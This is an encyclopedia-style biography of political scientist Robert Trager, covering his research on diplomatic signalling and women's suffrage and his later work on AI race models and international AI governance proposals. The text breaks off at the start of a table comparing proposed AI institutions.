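# Robert F. Trager: from political science at UCLA to AI governance at Oxford

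## Who is Robert Trager, and what posts has he held?

Robert F. Trager is a political scientist at the University of Oxford who works on the international governance of artificial intelligence. He co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) and is a senior research fellow at the university's Blavatnik School of Government. He is also International Governance Lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began in Oxford and later became independent of the university. Before that he spent well over a decade at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he studied how hostile states learn each other's intentions, especially why one state believes another's threats. He now designs rules for AI that rival states might accept, which raises a similar problem because governments that distrust each other still have to judge what the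 other side will do.

A few terms from international relations recur throughout his work. *Anarchy* is the absence of any authority above states to enforce their agreements. Governments that want something from each other therefore often use *coercion*, which means threatening another state with harm to make it act or refrain from acting. Whether a threat works depends largely on what the target believes about the sender's *resolve*, its willingness to fight over the issue rather than concede it. Nobody can observe resolve directly, and a state with little of it has good reason to pretend to have more. A *costly signal* helps because it directly costs the sender something. Mobilising troops, for example, is expensive, and a government that cares little about an issue will hesitate to pay for it. A *costless signal*, or cheap talk, has no direct cost; the usual example is a private diplomatic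 warning. Trager's main theoretical work, on diplomatic threats, explains how states can learn from such a warning even though a bluffer could give the same one.

### Education and posts

Trager earned a BA in philosophy from Middlebury College in 1995 and an MSc from the London School of Economics in 1997, with a thesis on liberalising financial services in developing countries. These details come from a curriculum vitae reproduced by CERIS, a school in Brussels. *Robert Trager*, a biography on UCLA's international pages, gives the same degrees and years. Trager also worked in investment banking at Lehman Brothers in New York, though no biography says in which years. UCLA's political science department places the job before his doctorate, while the other UCLA biography places it "prior to graduate school", which could mean before his MSc too.

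Trager received an MPhil from Columbia University in 2002 and a PhD in 2007, with a dissertation called *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*. He long planned a book with the same title, but the book Cambridge University Press published in 2017 is called *Diplomacy*. In its preface, he thanks Robert Jervis and Helen Milner as his "intellectual counselors". He also credits the theorists Jervis, James Fearon and Thomas Schelling, whose ideas run through the whole book.

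Before finishing his doctorate, Trager held a fellowship at Harvard's Olin Institute for Strategic Studies in 2004–05 and an Oxford fellowship in international relations and formal analysis (the use of mathematical models, chiefly from game theory) in 2005–06. He became an assistant professor at UCLA in 2006, a year before receiving his PhD, and an associate professor in 2013. He was a visiting associate professor at Yale in 2015–16. From 2017 to 2021 he was assistant director for research at UCLA's Burkle Center for International Relations.

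Trager's CV lists his associate professorship at UCLA as ending in 2017 and shows no later teaching post there, but GovAI's *Robert Trager* and several other biographies call him a professor at UCLA. UCLA probably promoted him in or after 2017 and his CV omits the promotion, but no biography gives a year. The political science department still lists him, with "Professor" at the top of the page and "associate professor" in the text below.

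The date of his move to Oxford is less certain. The CV dates all his current posts from 2021, but it is not a reliable source, since its publication list includes the *Springer Handbook of Lasers and Optics*, the work of a different Träger. The 2021 date may be right for GovAI, where he seems to have started under another title. FPRI's *Robert F. Trager*, an undated biography from an American foreign policy institute, lists him as a professor at UCLA and a "Senior Researcher" at GovAI. But 2021 looks too early for Oxford. In March 2023 the note on contributors to Barnhart and Trager (2023), in *How Women Make the World Safe for Democracy*, had him teaching at UCLA and leading GovAI's international work, and did not mention an Oxford post. On 17 October 2023 he spoke at All Souls College on the geopolitics of advanced AI. OxTalks' *Dr Robert Trager*, the university's listing of talks, gives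 his affiliation as Oxford, and the University of Oxford's notice of the event lists him as co-director of AIGI. These sources therefore first show the move between the spring and autumn of 2023, though contributors' notes can be out of date and he may have held posts at both universities for a while.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager* records that he was also associate editor of *International Studies Quarterly*, one of the field's leading journals. He also sat on the boards of the Burkle Center, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the University of California's institute on global conflict and cooperation. The OECD's *Robert Trager* lists him as a member of its Expert Group on AI Futures, and in 2026 the Technical Safety & Governance Lab's *Prof Robert Trager* listed him as a principal investigator. In 2015 a section of the International Studies Association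 gave him its best-article award for a paper on diplomatic signalling among several states.

### Terrorist groups and presidents

Besides the theory of diplomacy, Trager worked on whether threats can deter terrorists. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva 2005) disputes the three reasons usually given for thinking that deterrence is useless against terrorism, a view many scholars and officials held after the attacks of September 2001. The reasons are that terrorists are irrational, that they value their political ends far above anything a state could threaten, and that they cannot be found. The article sorts groups by their goals and by how strongly they hold them, then examines what penalties and rewards a state could attach to each group's choices.

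In reply to the point about political ends, Trager and Zagorcheva argue that a committed group may not be deterred by threats to its members' lives, but if it values its political programme above everything, a government can threaten that instead. The government can grant part of what the group wants on condition of good behaviour. Trager and Zagorcheva found this approach in the southern Philippines, where the American and Philippine governments were accommodating some aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a Muslim separatist movement, and threatening to withdraw that accommodation.

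In return, the two governments wanted the Front to distance itself from al-Qaida. Trager and Zagorcheva argued that using force against many groups at once gives them a common interest, whereas deterring local groups from cooperating with the most dangerous ones could break up the wider network. They thought the Front might even be coerced into handing over intelligence on al-Qaida operatives. This argument is much more modest than a claim that states can deter al-Qaida itself, and it rests heavily on a favourable case, because a separatist movement wants things that a government can grant in part and later withdraw. The article came early in a field that is still small. A literature review by the research firm NSI (2024) dates the study of deterring terrorism back just over two decades, compared with about eighty years for deterrence between states.

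In a second line of work, Trager studied how making threats affects leaders politically. Theorists of crisis bargaining use the term *audience costs* for the approval a leader loses by making a public threat and then backing down. If those costs are real, a public threat is a costly signal. They are hard to measure from history because presidents avoid the outcomes they expect voters to punish, so the worst penalties seldom appear in the record. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Trager and Lynn Vavreck, a UCLA colleague, addressed this problem with a large survey experiment. They randomly assigned the outcomes of a standard crisis model and measured approval of the president under each one, including those a real president would avoid.

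Approval was highest when the foreign state gave way. Before fighting began, the president largely controlled the size of the audience costs, because strong rhetoric made retreat more politically damaging. Trager and Vavreck found that a president could raise these costs enough to have an incentive to fight a war the country would not win. Such a threat is highly credible, and dangerous for the same reason. The president's party also mattered. The experiment measured people's responses to a crisis they had read about, so it is better evidence of the direction of these incentives than of their size in a real crisis, where news and opposition politicians compete with the president's account.

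### Women's votes and war

Trager's best-known claim outside his work on diplomacy is that women's suffrage made democracies more peaceful. He made it in a 2020 article in *International Organization* with Joslyn Barnhart, Elizabeth Saunders and Allan Dafoe, and in a 2023 book with Barnhart, *The Suffragist Peace*. Earlier research on the *democratic peace*, the finding that democracies rarely fight one another, had paid little attention to who could vote.

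The proposed mechanism has two steps. Women on average support the use of force less than men do, and once they can vote, leaders have to take that preference into account. For the first step, the book pools opinion surveys from many countries and periods and finds a steady gap between the sexes, except where humanitarian need or immediate self-defence outweighs other considerations. For the second, the researchers compared pairs of states between 1816 and 2010 and counted *militarised disputes*, in which a state threatens, displays or uses force. The figures below are relative to a pair of democracies in which women could vote.

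| Pair of states | Relative likelihood of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Two democracies, both with women's suffrage | 1 |
| Two democracies, one with women's suffrage | about 1 |
| Two democracies, neither with women's suffrage | 3.2 |
| Two autocracies | more than 3 |
| An autocracy and a democracy with women's suffrage | 3.8 |
| An autocracy and a democracy without it | 4.5 |

Democracies without women voters were thus about as quarrelsome among themselves as autocracies. In the same table, giving women the vote in just one of two democracies goes with a fall of roughly two thirds, while the same change in a democracy facing an autocracy goes with a fall of about a sixth. If women's votes restrain a government, they seem to do so mainly when the opponent is another democracy.

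Barnhart and Trager tested whether widening the electorate brings peace whoever the new voters are by looking at what happened before and after each reform. In the twenty years after women gained the vote, countries were 20 percent less likely to initiate conflict than in the twenty years before. Extending the vote only to men raised the likelihood of involvement in a dispute over the next twenty years by 27 percent. Their example is Britain, which doubled its electorate in 1884 and then began at least eight wars with non-European peoples within fifteen years.

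The contrast is evidence against the simple version of the objection, but weaker evidence than it looks. One figure is for starting conflicts and the other is for being involved in them. The reforms also cluster in different eras. Many extensions of the vote to men came during the age of colonial expansion, and Britain had been fighting colonial wars before 1884 too. Several large countries, including Germany in 1918 and Japan in 1945, gave women the vote at the end of a world war, so the war falls within the twenty years before the reform and the next twenty years start in peacetime.

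The book's historical cases are meant to illustrate this mechanism. In 1916 Woodrow Wilson's campaign appealed to women in the western states, where many could already vote, by presenting him as the peace candidate. In Britain, a 1938 poll found that 56 percent of women and 43 percent of men supported Neville Chamberlain's handling of Hitler. Karim (2024) points out in her review, *Suffragist Peace*, that both cases ended in war, but she accepts them as evidence that women's preferences factored into leaders' decisions and, in the American case, delayed the war. The British evidence is thinner, and Barnhart and Trager themselves say only that Chamberlain's belief in women's support "might have given him the push he needed".

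Critics had raised wider doubts about this kind of research before the book appeared. In *Does More Equality for Women Mean Less War?*, Cohen and Karim (2021) reviewed nearly a hundred studies, including the 2020 article, that link inequality between the sexes to violence. Researchers cannot assign suffrage or equality at random, and sceptics doubt that anyone can separate their effects from those of income or democracy. War also changes women's position, so the cause may run the other way. Cohen and Karim consider these problems serious but not fatal, since studies of democracy and economic development face the same ones. They recommend studying individuals and organisations, where researchers can test a mechanism more directly than with national totals.

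The historian Mona Siegel (2023), in *The peaceful case for giving women the vote*, called the book's overall argument "persuasive, if not perfect". Two other reviewers disagreed about its treatment of women as a group. Karim objects that it treats women as too alike, when their preferences differ by race, class and experience, and politicians listen to some women far more than to others. Torres-Beltran (2024), in *The Suffragist Peace*, thinks the book avoids that fault by acknowledging that women did not share one vision of peace. The statistical claim requires only an average difference, so variety among women does not refute it. Karim's more damaging point is that other researchers have found no gap between men and women in some countries, including some in the Middle East. The detailed cases come from the United States and Europe, and the shorter ones, from Israel, Liberia and Japan,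 concern women's peace movements. Karim notes that such movements existed before women could vote, so it is unclear how much of their influence came from the ballot.

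## What did his research show about threats between states?

If a bluffer can give the same private warning as a government that means to fight, an opponent should learn nothing from it. James Fearon, one of the theorists Trager credits, developed this argument in the 1990s with formal models of crisis bargaining. He acknowledged that the importance of cheap talk in international disputes was still unclear, but his work as a whole implied that only costly signals change minds. If so, most of what ambassadors tell each other in private has little effect on whether their countries fight.

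*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010), an article that shares its title with his dissertation, starts from a case that is hard to reconcile with this view. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. The reply was private, so the German public could not punish the government for backing down. It was also vague enough that Germany could have stayed out of a war without being shown to have lied. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria, and a Russian diplomat later wrote that his government dropped the idea of declaring war because of the warning from Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor.

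Trager's explanation depends on how Russia could respond. In earlier models, the target of a threat either gives in or stands firm. Real targets also build weapons, look for allies, mobilise or strike first, and these reactions can hurt the threatening state even if it later backs down. Germany had recently defeated France and dreaded an alliance between France and Russia. Bismarck wrote in a circular that even a tacit threat could push the Tsar into alliances that would harm both countries. Germany would not have run that risk if it had cared little about Austria, so running it showed how much Germany cared. The warning still counts as a costless signal because the danger came entirely from Russia's reaction.

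The documents show that Bismarck feared what would happen if he was believed, and that the Russians changed their expectations. Trager infers that the Russians reasoned from Bismarck's willingness to take the risk. The Franco-Russian alliance came only about fifteen years later, after other quarrels, but Trager's argument requires only that both governments thought it possible in 1876. In the preface to his 2017 book, Trager finds the same fear in the Cuban missile crisis. John F. Kennedy did not want to announce that the United States would destroy the Soviet missiles in four days, because the Soviets might announce within three days that the missiles had nuclear warheads.

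In Trager's model, threats convey information only when the target's reaction is uncertain. If the target will almost certainly give in, even governments unwilling to fight will make threats, so the target learns nothing from them. If it will almost certainly resist and arm itself, a government willing to fight does better to keep quiet and attack before the target is prepared. Strong governments therefore have a reason to appear weak, whereas in most models of crises weak ones try to appear strong. Trager calls the result a "diplomatically avoidable war". The target would have given in if it had known the attacker was willing to fight, but the attacker could not be sure of that and did not want to give the target time to prepare.

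He illustrates the incentive with Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. A warning would most likely have led Iraq to ready its air defences, so Israel gave none. This was probably not an avoidable war, since Trager did not expect Iraq to comply. Diplomats have long been familiar with the idea. In a review of research, *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, Trager (2016) cites François de Callières, who advised in 1716 that a ruler should threaten just before striking, to leave the victim no time to find allies.

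### The worked example

The 2010 model has three steps. First, the threatener makes a threat or stays silent. The target then decides whether to take an action the threatener opposes and whether to prepare for war. Finally, either side may attack. In Trager's example, the threatener wins a war with probability 0.5, or 0.3 if the target has prepared. The winner takes the whole prize, worth 1. The status quo is worth 0.6 to the threatener and 0.4 to the target, and these values swap if the target takes the action. Each side also has a cost of war that only it knows.

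Preparing lowers the target's payoff by 0.2 and gives it a 0.7 chance of victory, so a prepared war is worth 0.5 to it, minus its losses from fighting. Backing down is worth 0.4, so a target resists a threat if those losses are below 0.1. For a prepared target, they are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.015 to 0.265, so 34% of targets resist and 66% back down. The targets that resist also attack, even if the threatener retreats, because once prepared they gain more from war than from peace.

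The threatener has to weigh a 66% chance of keeping the status quo against a 34% chance of fighting a prepared enemy. If it stays silent, the target takes the action and leaves it with 0.4. Writing *c* for its war cost, a threat is worthwhile when

0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × (0.3 − *c*) > 0.4,

which holds when *c* is below about 0.288. But the threatener would carry out the threat against an unprepared target only if 0.5 − *c* is more than 0.4, so only if *c* is below 0.1. Threateners with costs between 0.1 and 0.288 are bluffing, and those with higher costs say nothing. Trager reports that 14% of threateners are willing to fight and 46% make a threat. On hearing one, the target raises its estimate that the threatener would fight from 14% to 31% (14 divided by 46). On hearing none, it lowers the estimate to zero and takes the action every time.

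These percentages do not follow from the threatener's costs printed in the article, which range from 0.15 to 0.75. On that range nobody would fight, since even the lowest cost is above 0.1. A range of 0.015 to 0.615 reproduces all the percentages. The article's two cut-offs, 0.235 and 0.42, are also about 0.135 higher than the 0.1 and 0.288 that the model's formulas give. This looks like an error in reporting the costs, and it does not undermine the result about beliefs.

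The war figures are a more serious matter. Trager writes that the risk of war is 14% without communication and can fall to 4% with it. He gets the 4% when the target's highest possible war cost is slightly greater than in the main example, which makes the target a little more likely to back down. The table applies the model's rules to both cases, using the corrected range of costs.

| | Main example | Case reported as 4% |
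|---|---|---|
| Threateners that make a threat | 46% | 55% |
| Threatened targets that resist and fight | 34% | 31% |
| Risk of war with a threatener willing to fight | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Risk of war with a bluffer | 10.7% | 12.7% |
| Total risk of war with communication | 15.5% | 17.1% |
| Risk of war without communication | 14.2% | 14.2% |

Communication prevents most of the wars that states willing to fight would otherwise start, because the states they threaten usually back down. But it also leads bluffers to make threats, and some of their targets prepare and attack. The most likely explanation for the 4% is that it leaves out the wars caused by bluffing. When those wars are counted, communication raises the risk of war.

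In this example, communication never lowers the risk of war, even when the target is more likely to resist. If the target's highest cost is lower than in the main example, a threat can become very informative, raising the target's estimate from 14% to 49% in one of Trager's cases. But few threateners make one, because the most resolved now attack without warning, and the total risk of war is again 14%.

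Trager states in the article's abstract that this form of communication reduces the likelihood of conflict in simulations. The publisher's page showed no correction or comment in September 2024. His proofs that costless threats can convey information and that resolved states may hide their resolve do not depend on the simulation. The problem also may not apply to a case like 1876, where a bluffer risked a hostile alliance rather than an immediate attack. But the example does not support the more hopeful conclusion that private threats make war less likely.

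### What a large demand reveals

A second model, from *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager 2013), better supports that conclusion. Trager built it by changing Fearon's 1995 model, in which the target makes a single final offer and the two sides can divide the disputed good as finely as they like. In Fearon's model, a target that knew exactly how resolved its opponent was would offer it just enough to make peace no worse than war. A resolved state therefore gains nothing by being believed, and neither resolved nor unresolved states have any reason to make their statements credible.

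Trager instead assumed that both sides share the benefit of avoiding war, and that a larger demand is more likely to be refused even if the threat behind it is credible. A state that would settle for a compromise then has something to lose by exaggerating. In his simulation, there is a 20% chance that the target is willing to grant a full demand and a 60% chance that it is willing to grant a moderate one. Only a state that cares a great deal about the difference between the two will hold out for its full demand, so the target can be sure that a state that holds out will fight for it.

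His historical example is Austria in 1859, when the kingdom of Piedmont was encouraging revolts in Austria's Italian provinces. A compromise was available in which Piedmont would disarm and Austria would pull its troops back from the border, but Austria insisted that Piedmont disarm without an Austrian withdrawal. The British ambassador in Vienna concluded that he had "not the smallest hope" of Austria accepting the compromise. Trager thinks the ambassador probably reasoned that Austria had given up a deal it could easily have had.

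A second case comes from February 1991, when Iraq offered to leave Kuwait in 21 days and the United States demanded that it leave in seven. The shorter timetable would have forced the Iraqi army to abandon equipment, and Iraq was very unlikely to accept it. Trager argues that the Iraqi government could infer from this demand that the Americans were ready to fight, but he does not show that it did.

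Trager uses the same model to explain why states offer compromises that make them look weak. The target learns from a moderate demand that its opponent might accept even less, but a state may put up with that for a better chance of getting something. A state in this model does not have to risk war to be believed, because the target cannot attack. Trager proves that communication never makes war more likely in the model, provided the state making the demand is unlikely to be one that would accept almost any offer. In the main version, he assumes there may be no compromise both sides prefer to war. He defends this as a fair description of what governments know in a crisis, and shows that similar signalling is possible without this assumption if the two sides have to agree on the terms together.

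### *Diplomacy* and the British papers

Trager's 2017 book, *Diplomacy*, includes both mechanisms in a wider theory, along with two others that involve third states. One of these, explained in the 2015 article *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, concerns promises to a weaker ally, or *protégé*. A promise of support may embolden the ally to start a war, so a government unwilling to fight will hesitate to give one. An adversary can learn from the promise without hearing it, because the ally starts to bargain harder. This works only if the two allies' interests are close enough and the protector is powerful, but not too powerful.

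The other concerns approaches to a possible partner. A state that offers concessions to win another's friendship risks being exploited, and it has most reason to offer them if it expects trouble with a third state. Trager uses this to explain why British officials sometimes concluded that Russia had become more hostile to Austria, or Germany more hostile to France and Russia. In the book, Trager also accepts an older explanation, which Anne Sartori had worked out most fully, that states avoid bluffing to protect their reputation for honesty.

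To find out whether officials reasoned in these ways, Trager and a team of students worked from 2007 to 2014 coding the Confidential Print, the papers that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet, its own officials and the monarch. *The Inference Dataset* (2017), an appendix to the book, explains the method. Each entry records a conclusion that British officials drew between 1855 and July 1914 about the security policy of Austria-Hungary, France, Germany or Russia, and the reason they gave for it. The team made two entries if one event led to two conclusions, but entered a repeated inference only once and noted how often it was repeated. A second dataset covers demands, offers and assurances by European powers other than Britain, but only from 1900 to 1914.

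Trager reports that about half of the conclusions came from diplomatic encounters, and far fewer from military factors such as arms building or calculations of relative power. This counts against the view that only costly signals matter. He describes the chapter that presents these data, *How Perceptions of Intentions Form* (Trager 2017), as the first systematic study of how leaders draw such inferences from many kinds of source. The datasets also support some specific predictions. For example, the British learned more from a weaker state's threat than from a stronger state's, as the 2010 model implies, because the weaker state risks more by making an enemy.

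Trager also tested the theory on the lead-up to both world wars. He argues that Britain's concessions over Czechoslovakia in 1938 led Germany to expect more concessions, and he takes Germany's larger demands afterwards as confirmation. This is weaker evidence than the British papers, because Hitler could have planned to ask for more whatever Britain did.

### The reviewers' objections

Four scholars reviewed the book for the online forum H-Diplo, which published their reviews with Trager's response in *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020). All four admired it. Brian Rathbun, a long-standing critic of models that assume rational actors, thought it worked because it implicitly relied on irrational ones. He asked why an outrageous demand should make a rational government walk away when it could make an outrageous demand of its own. He thought the answer was spite. People punish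 greed even when doing so hurts them too, and because everyone expects this, a state that risks the punishment shows how much it cares.

Trager replied that the explanation does not require outrage. Suppose a country refuses a demand to give up its nuclear weapons programme or face war. Giving up some of its conventional forces instead would weaken it without preventing the war, so it would sensibly look for a protector or strike first. This is a good answer for demands that threaten a state's security. It is less convincing for Rathbun's other example, in which American tariffs on Chinese steel lead China to stop helping the United States over North Korea, because China also benefits from that cooperation.

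Trager conceded that his models depend on what each side expects of the other. In some situations, concessions will be a sign of weakness if everyone takes them as one, and will sometimes be a search for mutual benefit if everyone is ready to see them that way. The mathematics does not determine which expectations prevail, and he accepted that emotion, culture or past behaviour might.

Marcus Holmes objected that Trager treats resolve and intention as the same thing. Austria's refusal to compromise in 1859 showed that it was firm, but a firm state might keep negotiating or look for allies without ever intending to fight. Trager did not answer this directly, but he did respond to Holmes's suggestion that states may form their intentions during talks instead of arriving with them. He pointed out that in his models too, no one knows at the start what they will do at the end, because their choices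 depend on what they learn along the way.

Holmes also doubted that both sides would always agree on what counts as a large demand. Egyptian president Anwar Sadat sacrificed a great deal by visiting Israel in 1977, yet Israeli leaders still suspected a trick. Trager agreed that signals need a shared understanding, and added that all deliberate communication does. Holmes also asked how long an inference remains valid, a question Trager left for later research. Most of the book's cases concern what a state will do within days or months, but a dispute over a nuclear programme can last for decades.

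Sartori's criticism applies most directly to the finding that half of British inferences came from diplomacy. Officials write to persuade their superiors and to look good, and they may not know the reasons for their own beliefs. The Foreign Office's job was diplomacy, so its staff may have written more about what they heard from diplomats than about armies, and War Office papers might show a different balance. The figure of one half is therefore best read as describing the Foreign Office's papers. Trager acknowledged that stated reasons may be rationalisations and left the problem to future work. Sartori noted that he does not rely on the documents alone, since his case studies compare what officials wrote with what governments did.

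Todd Hall took the point about evidence further, arguing that prejudice may determine which signals officials notice, and that a signal nobody noticed leaves no record. Trager granted that what officials left unsaid may matter as much as what they wrote. Hall also worried that combining different schools of thought would hide disagreements between them. Trager answered that a rationalist model is a proposal about one kind of social world, and that scholars should test it against other proposals.

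Hall's remaining objection was about the period. The diplomats in the British papers were experienced and shared the same rules, whereas the Bolsheviks, when they first came to power, did not even agree with them on what diplomacy was. Trager had admitted in the book that his findings depend on particular international cultures. That dependence is clearer in his reply to Rathbun, because his models assume that each side knows how the other will interpret a threat or a concession.

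## How did he come to work on AI, and what international rules has he proposed?

Trager was writing about AI before he held a post in the field. His 2019 working paper deals with autonomous weapons and threats, and a 2020 biography lists AI among his projects. From 2019 he was writing papers with Allan Dafoe, the founder of GovAI and one of his co-authors on women's suffrage. By 2021 this work included a mathematical model of dangerous technology races. The acknowledgements in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) link the model to that year's meeting of the American Political Science Association.

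He most likely joined GovAI in 2021 as a senior researcher, and by March 2023 he was leading its international work. UCLA seems to have remained his main employer. In July 2022, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) listed him only as an associate professor there and listed his co-author, Eoghan Stafford, under GovAI. If UCLA made Trager a full professor, it probably did so after that.

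His affiliations on papers from 2023 also help date his move to Oxford. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists him at the Blavatnik School and GovAI in July, three months before the All Souls talk. An article published that November lists him at both UCLA and the Blavatnik School, so he probably did hold posts at both universities for a while.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

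In all three of Trager's race models, two states want to be first with a powerful technology whose failures would hurt both. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, each state has one of three levels of knowledge. The leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the most capable version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster. Waiting gives both states a chance to learn more, and a state that reaches level 3 can deploy without risk.

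A state gets a payoff of 0 if it wins, and every state gets −1 if there is a disaster. A state that loses gets a payoff between the two, and the size of that loss is called *enmity*. In one example, enmity is 0.3, each state has a 25% chance per round of moving up a level, and a cautious deployment by a level 2 state carries a 5% risk of disaster. Stafford and colleagues then vary the risk of deploying the most capable version. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the model's rules to three values of that risk.

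| Risk of each full deployment | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | deploys fully | deploys fully | deploy fully | 17% |
| 18% | deploys cautiously | waits | deploy fully | 9% |
| 22% | waits | waits | deploy cautiously | 4% |

If engineers cut the risk of the most capable version from 22% to 16%, the chance of disaster roughly quadruples, because states that would have waited now deploy immediately. Further improvements help, but even at 5%, the lowest risk the example allows, the race ends in disaster about 5% of the time. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back a safety finding until they can reduce the risk substantially.

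This advice is uncomfortable, and the example makes it look more certain than it is. The sudden jumps happen because the example assumes that both governments know the exact risk and that each knows what the other will do. Real governments would disagree about whether a risk was 16% or 22%, so a modest improvement in safety might change their behaviour only a little. The figures also assume that the two states act as safely as they could in the example, and real states might act less safely.

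More enmity between the states never lowers the risk in this model, and the level of enmity determines whether a close race is safer than an unequal one. If the states are only moderately hostile, the lagging state waits until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the lagging state's inferior technology has a decent chance of working, it deploys that technology before it understands the risks, and the world would be safer if it caught up. A lagging state with no realistic chance gives up.

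The basic idea about laggards now has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round, whereas players in the 2022 model look only at the current state of the race. Because the participants were individuals playing a game, the experiment cannot show how much a government would risk.

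### Paying a rival to stop

*The IAEA Solution* models a race between two states, a leader and a laggard. Each round, both states decide whether to pay for research, which can produce a useful discovery, an accident that hurts both, or eventually a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take. The leader can try to persuade the laggard to leave the race. Under the proposed bargain, the laggard stops researching, and each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either cheats, both go back to racing.

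Whether the bargain holds depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. In Stafford and Trager's plotted example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it could well win. When the gap is three or more, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears being overtaken. Both keep to the bargain only when the gap is two. If near-term discoveries are worth less than in this example, a large enough gap can end the race without any bargain.

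Paying the laggard would not work as well as sharing knowledge, because the leader would stop paying once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard, foreseeing this, would refuse the offer. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The paper's name comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear power if they forgo nuclear weapons.

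The gap is hard to measure. Stafford and Trager set aside the question of how to count research progress, and suggest that a leader could hand over everything it had learned up to a certain date. But when a gap of two leads to peace and a gap of three leads to a race, two governments that count differently may disagree about whether they have a deal.

### What rivals know about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, November 2023) compares races in which states know each other's capabilities with races in which they know only their own. In the model, each state chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its technology works without a disaster. Each unit of safety reduces the technology's performance by one unit. Better performance raises a state's chance of winning, and the more *decisive*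 the race, the more a small lead raises that chance.

The result is easiest to work out when the better performer always wins and both capabilities are public. Winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and losing to a rival whose technology works is worth 1 − *η*, where *η* is enmity. If the leader chooses safety *s*, a laggard that accepts defeat can expect (1 − *η*)*s*. It will not cut its own safety below that figure, because winning would then be worth less than losing. The leader only has to match the laggard's performance at that point, so it can afford to be safer by exactly the gap in capability, Δ:

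*s* − (1 − *η*)*s* = Δ, which gives *s* = Δ/*η*.

With enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is one third, so two races in three end in disaster. A gap of 0.6 halves that risk, and a gap of 0.9 removes it. In this model, close races are always the most dangerous, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a race with a hostile laggard can be more dangerous than a tie, because a state that is behind also understands its technology less well. Which model fits AI better depends on whether the knowledge that makes a system powerful also makes it safe.

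When capabilities are secret, states cannot tell that a race is close, which helps, but weak states cut safety without knowing whether they need to. If capabilities range evenly from 0 to 3 and enmity is again 0.9, the model's formulas for a fully decisive race give a 27% chance of disaster with public capabilities and 13% with private ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that secrecy can be more dangerous than openness when luck matters more, so openness between rivals can raise or lower the risk. They also found that a race is more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too.

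Their historical cases are suggestive, but other causes could also explain what happened. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published their results openly. As the estimates narrowed, American spending rose sharply, and the project carried out its first test despite a physicist's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a race becoming more decisive. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would explain much of the hurry.

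### Certifying countries instead of companies

None of these models includes an authority that could make both sides slow down. In August 2023 Trager and eleven co-authors proposed a way for states to enforce common rules without such an authority. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries and leave each one to regulate its own companies.

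Under the scheme, national regulators in the countries where companies build advanced AI would first agree on minimum standards with the IAIO and the companies, chiefly to address threats to public safety. The standards might require a government to license training runs that use more than about 10²⁴ calculations, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The calculation threshold would change as methods improved.

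The IAIO would then examine each country and certify it if it had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. A government that wanted its companies to sell abroad would therefore have a commercial reason to regulate them.

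Punishing rule-breakers is costly, so governments often leave it to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with uncertified states would lose its own certificate, so governments would have to organise to avoid enforcing the rules. They admit that this makes the scheme harder to launch and more brittle, since others might follow if one large market left.

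The design borrows from three bodies:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well countries oversee their airlines. If a country falls short, the American regulator can ban its airlines from the United States.
- The International Maritime Organization audits countries' shipping rules, and ports elsewhere can detain or turn away ships from those that fail.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) checks countries' laws against money laundering, and whether they work in practice, and publishes lists of the weakest.

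As evidence that such schemes work, Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for some of that fall. They also report that the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This shows that pressure can change laws, but, as they acknowledge, it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. The analogy also has a practical weakness, because airport staff can see which airline has landed, but customs officers cannot see which AI model helped to design a pump.

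The proposal covers all AI except what states build under their own authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, companies build most of the leading systems, and American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with $3 billion from their government. Second, governments were already discussing civilian rules, while arms control is slow and often fails. Third, inspectors could learn methods from civilian AI that might later work for military AI.

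### The alternatives

The IAIO is a detailed version of one of four institutions that Ho and colleagues had compared a month earlier. Those colleagues included Barnhart and Dafoe, who had written about suffrage with Trager and by then worked at Google DeepMind.

| Proposed institution | Purpose | Existing models | Main difficulties |
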